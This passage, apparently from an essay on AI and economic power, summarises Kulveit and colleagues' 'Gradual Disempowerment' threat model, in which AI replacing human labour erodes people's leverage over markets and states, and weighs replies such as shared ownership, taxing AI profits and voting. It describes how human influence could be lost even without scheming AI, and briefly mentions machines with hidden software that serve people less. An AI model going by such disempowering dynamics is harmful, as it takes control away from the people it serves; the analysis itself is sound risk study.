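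Even with dozens of providers and cheap hardware for everyone, people's wants would still count in the market according to the money behind them, as when the buyer with $4 lost her hour of AI to someone who wanted a birthday poem. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. On average, each of those businesses brings in about 400 times as much revenue as one of the others.

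Most people get their money by working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if AI did the work instead. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and wages have taken around 60 percent of national income for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and customers have money because they are paid too. Kulveit and colleagues think this mutual need does more to make the economy serve people than deliberate acts such as boycotts and strikes, and that people easily overlook it because nobody has seen an economy without it.

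This change can happen without anyone intending it. Competition pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI, as Hendrycks also argued. Young people see little point in training for a job that AI may soon take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled workers and more reason to automate. Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, the economy can still end up mostly serving something other than people.

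Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is an important reason why states built schools and extended political rights. They compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to oil-rich "rentier states", which can ignore their citizens because their money comes from elsewhere. The same dependence on people protects a country against a coup, but in an AI-funded state it would weaken even if nobody were plotting to seize power.

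Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can influence one another for harm as easily as for good, so we can't count on the state to rein in the economy, or on culture to rein in the state. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby, and more money to do it with.

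In a milder version, people get richer while their influence shrinks. For example, 100 people might share wages equally while ten of them own all the capital. At first the economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to wages. Then AI takes over all the work and output rises to $500.

| | People do the work | AI does the work | AI does the work, with a 30% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $500 | $500 |
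| Income of the 90 without capital | $54 | $0 | $135 |
| Their share of the total | 54% | 0% | 27% |

With the tax, the 90 are two and a half times as rich as before, but their influence over what the economy produces has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

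*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people could still do some valuable work better than AI, wages could hold up or even rise. But rising wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages grow for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has taken over all of them.

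The spending data fit either view. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, which is too little to replace anyone. But the median among the top 1 percent is about $10,200, or more than $120,000 a year, as much as a good salary. Menlo reports that 55 percent of the new spending came from new budgets, so up to 45 percent came from existing budgets for software or labour.

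### Shares, taxes and votes

The simplest reply is that people could own the machines. If the 100 people in the example had equal shares in the capital, the 90 would get $450 of the $500 and wouldn't need anybody's permission to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital, but they doubt that owners would stay in charge, because a company whose owners insist on understanding its decisions would be slower than its rivals.

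Owners who spend their income also fall behind those who reinvest it. Suppose two funds start out equal and earn 10 percent a year. One pays out a fifth of its earnings to people and the other reinvests everything. The second fund is two and a half times as large as the first after 50 years, and more than six times as large after 100. Similarly, among Ely and Szentes' machines, the ones that made less for people spread. A fund is easier to deal with than a machine with hidden software, though, because its accounts show its payouts and a government can tax what it keeps.

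The second reply is to tax AI profits and share out the money. The 90 people would get their $135, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because people who live on payments from the state lose their economic leverage over it, while the state gains leverage over them. In the comparable case of oil, Norway has stayed democratic despite its revenues, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that the order matters.

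Voting is the most direct answer to a market that weights people by money, since each person has one vote however little she earns. With the tax, the 90 have 27 percent of the income but 90 percent of the votes, easily enough to raise the tax or give everyone shares. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form but lose much of their meaning. Politicians would rely on AI to tell them what to pass and even what the law is, and a state with automated police and officials could ignore election results with less risk.

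Their objection is weakest for the near future. Governments still need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives voters leverage beyond their votes. If voters want broad ownership of AI, or a dividend that a later government would find hard to cancel, they have more power to insist on it now than they would after machines took over most of that work.
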